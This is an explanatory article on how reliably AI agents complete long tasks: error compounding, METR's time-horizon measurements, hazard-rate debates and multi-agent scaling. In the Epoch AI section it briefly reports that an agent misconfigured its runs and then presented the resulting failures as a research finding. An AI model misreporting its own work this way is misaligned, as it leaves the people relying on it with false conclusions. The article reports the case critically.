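Assume that an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and that one wrong step ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n, the same product that makes scores on long exact answers jump. Setting this to 0.5 gives the length it completes half the time:

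n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Reliability per step, p | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, n, the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore complete tasks ten times as long. Improving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step has this effect, though the gain would look trivial on a test of single steps.

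*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. For the length to double five times, from 1 step to 32, single-step reliability has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. Each doubling adds less to the single-step score than the one before.

However, if halving the error rate takes 47 times the compute, so does doubling the length of task an agent can complete. The formula also assumes that reliability stays the same throughout a task and that the agent never corrects a mistake, which may not be true of real agents.

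### A long task that needs no planning

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The prompt supplies the plan and the facts, so any failure must come from errors in carrying out the steps.

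The researchers tested Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the assumption of constant reliability did not hold even for this task.

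Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although most of the models were about equally good at the first turn. The benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, but each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law. Extra knowledge can't explain the benefit, because the task doesn't require any. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may do the same calculation in several places at once, which would average out some errors. Combining several answers from the same model did not give a similar benefit.

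Accuracy probably fell because the text the model had to read grew longer with every turn and contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. The drop was smaller for larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100.

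When Sinha and colleagues put more errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the largest of these models. They call this self-conditioning. One likely cause is pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total becomes more probable. Removing the earlier turns from the text reduced the effect, but asking the model to check its answers did not fully remove it.

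Qwen models trained with RL to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained them to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. Their reasoning from earlier turns was also removed from the context, so they worked out each turn more independently.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could add up in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176, all with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 9,800 steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A model can add numbers in any order, so this part of the test is less sequential than most work.

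Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic tests of agents, including one in which they shop on a website. But adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, where an agent has many possible actions and may have several good plans. Doing well on the simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long work. A run also counts as failed after its first error, even if the model later corrects it.

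### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In real work, an error does lasting harm only if it stays in the result. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors. The rate of lasting errors is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and the length completed half the time is about

n ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − r)).

For an agent that gets 99% of steps right:

| Share of errors repaired | Steps completed half the time |
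|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| 50% | 138 |
| 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 6,931 |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can complete tasks as long as if it made a tenth as many. Repairs add steps, but not many if errors are rare. With one error in every 100 steps and ten extra steps for each repair, a task takes about 10% more steps.

Whether an agent can repair its errors depends on the task as well as on the model. In programming, tests catch many errors within seconds, and the agent can undo a bad edit. An agent has no comparable test for whether a research question is promising, and it can't take back an email it has sent. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and can't detect 5% of those errors, it has at most a 50% chance of completing a task of about 1,400 steps, however well it repairs the rest.

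Step counts are hard to compare across real tasks, because one step may be a keystroke and another a design decision. Researchers therefore usually measure a task's length by how long it takes a person.

### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR chose this measure because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out the individual steps.

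The measurement has three stages. People with relevant expertise first do each task while METR times them, and METR estimates the time for tasks without a successful human attempt. The agent then attempts the same tasks. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. The fitted curve can be written as

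success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The success rate is 80% where (t/h)^β equals 0.25, so the 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/β). If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours if β is 1, but only 1.2 hours if β is 0.6. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful to a company that needs reliable work, and it can be far shorter than the 50% horizon.

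The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long a person would take. The agent may finish in one hour or need several attempts. The number applies to METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and other research skills, so it doesn't mean that the agent can do half of everything that takes a person 12 hours.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a simpler description of METR's data. In this description, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life, which equals the agent's 50% horizon. This is the formula for independent steps, with human minutes in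 place of steps.

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

Ord found that this model fitted the 2025 data well. Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which a κ of 1 means a constant failure rate and a smaller κ means that the rate falls as tasks get longer. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Hamilton found a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With a κ of 0.7 and the same one-hour horizon, the predictions change considerably:

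| Human time | Success with a constant failure rate | Success with κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 87% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% |

In 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". This could happen if agents made most of their errors early, for example by misunderstanding the task, or became better at fixing errors once they knew the material.

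Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 4 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The failure rate is constant within each kind. The agent then completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, an agent that completed 45% of one-hour tasks would complete only 4% of four-hour tasks. The risk appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Zhao proves that the curves reported so far fit a falling, constant or rising risk within each task.

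Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. At the 50% horizon, an agent therefore tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others, so running it again helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest.

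Zhao also tested whether the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task. In four experiments, two open reasoning models carried out a list of checkable steps and then a list twice as long that began with the same steps. In every experiment, the models did those shared steps less accurately in the longer version. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the difference. Like the results of Sinha and colleagues, this suggests that simply making a task longer can make its individual steps less reliable. A separate analysis of METR's repeated attempts, which Zhao cites, also estimated that the risk of failure rises within a task, but it assumed that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones.

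### From minutes to days

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. This changed the estimates for individual models, in two cases by more than half. The table gives the new estimates for five models, and the result for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a few weeks later:

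| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about seven months, but it was 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March she thought that forecast was much too low.

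In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published a major update to the test, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. The new rate lies between the two recent ones from January, so it confirms that progress is faster than before 2023 but doesn't show that progress has accelerated again.

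Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

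Neither task gives an agent quick feedback. A programmer can run a new test within seconds, but it may take weeks to find out whether a new evaluation measures anything interesting. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may not extend to other work. Two kinds of judgement task are too few to estimate a separate time horizon, but they are a reason not to apply the main trend to all research work.

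### How precise the horizons are

Capabilities "are getting harder to measure", as METR put it in the title of its November update. Opus 4.6 solved so many of the older tasks that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a stronger model, METR needs tasks that take people days or weeks, and paying experts to do each one several times is expensive. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January test and estimated the rest.

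*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in the human times matter. If those times were all too high or too low by about as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor.

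But an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If METR assigned better experts to harder tasks, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Equal steps on the scale also may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose with length among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4 came from crossing this easier range, while the later growth from one hour to 12 hours came after it.

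### A trend over time, not a law in compute

METR plots time horizons against release dates, so the trend combines the effects of larger training runs, better data, better algorithms, more RL and better harnesses. It doesn't show how much a given increase in compute alone would lengthen the time horizon.

Growth in training compute alone does not seem to explain the growth in horizons. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If it were the only cause, horizons that double every seven months would be growing as C^0.74, where C is training compute, and horizons that double every 3.6 months as C^1.44. Ten times the compute would then multiply the horizon by 5.5 in the first case and by 27 in the second. A scaling law in compute should not change that much from one period to the next. Also, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train,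 well below the largest earlier runs.

The step formula gives another rough comparison if we assume that an agent's error rate per step is proportional to the reducible loss in pretraining. In Besiroglu's refit, this loss falls with compute as C^(−0.18), so the horizon would grow as C^0.18. If compute grew fivefold a year, the horizon would double only every 29 months. If better recipes also tripled the effect of compute each year, it would double about every 17 months. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds, and a small fall in loss could remove many of the errors that matter for agents. But horizons have grown much faster than these estimates, which suggests that lower pretraining loss is not the main reason. Longer reasoning, RL and error repair are more likely causes.

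Forecasters have tried to predict agents' scores from compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on past results from 38 models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and used that to predict the score. These measures included the factor that best summarised a model's results on many benchmarks, and the model's Elo rating, which rises when people prefer its answers to those of other models.

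Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' benchmark scores by predicting Elo rating from release date and then benchmark score from Elo rating, so compute did not enter directly. They predicted results for the beginning of 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. An agent with a simple general-purpose harness would fix 54% of the faults, and a state-of-the-art agent 87%. The 33-point gap shows how much performance depends on the harness and on the effort put into getting good results from a model. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for gains from using more inference compute.

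### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result. Employees often give agents vaguer requests that depend on a company's own code and habits. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Its ratios imply that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

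For comparison, he estimated METR horizons from models' ECI scores. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A second comparison used the strongest model available on 1 September, which had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, and gave ratios of 133 and 177. The first comparison is fairer because it uses the same models. If both comparisons use the same internal figures, the second gives ratios about four times as large only because it uses a stronger model.

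Converting ECI to a time horizon adds uncertainty, especially for long tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12. An error of that size would explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

The 80% level is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. Some requests may be impossible, or so unclear that no agent could meet them. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on all other tasks:

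| Share of tasks that always fail | 80% horizon as a share of the half-life on other tasks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 15% | 9% |
| 19% | 2% |
| 20% or more | No length reaches 80% |

If 19% of requests fail regardless of length, the 80% horizon is 18 times shorter than it would be without those failures. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. A 50% horizon would be much less sensitive to such tasks and would make a better comparison.

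Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A constant share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain this, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor in both months. But employees may give harder tasks to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam has little data from Anthropic, whose models may perform differently. His evidence supports a large gap between tidy tests and ordinary requests, although the size of the gap is uncertain. It doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

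Epoch AI tested the same gap by giving agents work that its own employees do, such as designing charts and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

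An agent that meets 65% of the requirements has not necessarily finished 65% of the work, because a report with a serious mistake in one part may be useless until a person finds and corrects it. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 95% of the time would meet all ten only about 60% of the time.

The agents did best on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis. They did worse when they had to recognise a style from examples or decide what mattered. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output tokens too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The mistake was easy to fix, but the agent missed it, so its conclusions from those runs were unreliable.

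Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The company now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that agents can do, the average score will understate how much of the company's work has been automated.

The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, shows rapid progress from a low starting point. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%, about twice the 8.3% of Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the models themselves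 account for only part of the increase.

### Adding more agents

A company can also divide a long task among several agents. The time this saves depends on how much of the work can happen at once. If a job takes one agent ten hours and eight of those hours can be split, four agents need four hours and eight agents need three. Adding more agents can never bring the time below two hours. The agents also have to agree on what each is doing, and the number of pairs that may need to communicate grows quickly, from one pair with two agents to 28 with eight and 190 with 20.

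*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared five ways of organising the work, with the same tools, prompts and compute for each:

| Arrangement | How the agents work together |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything |
| Independent | Several agents work without communicating |
| Centralized | A coordinator directs the others |
| Decentralized | Agents communicate directly with one another |
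| Hybrid | A coordinator directs the agents, which also communicate directly |

The study tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. More capable models did better on average in all five arrangements. Adding agents helped when the arrangement suited the structure of the task and lowered performance when it didn't. Agents can easily divide a search through many documents, for example. When every step depends on the last, extra agents have little to do in parallel, and each handover can lose information. Each arrangement had the same compute, so tokens used for messages between agents were unavailable for the task itself.

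The best number of agents also depends on what a developer wants to minimize. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications together. Tokens per agent fell until there were around eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the effort. Total token use kept rising beyond that point, so eight agents did not use the fewest tokens overall. Using fewer tokens per agent also doesn't show that the finished application was better.

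Extra agents can improve reliability if some of them check the others' work. By the repair formula, a checker that catches 90% of lasting errors lets the group complete tasks about ten times as long. The gain is smaller if the checker uses the same model as the agent it checks, because it is more likely to accept that agent's mistakes.
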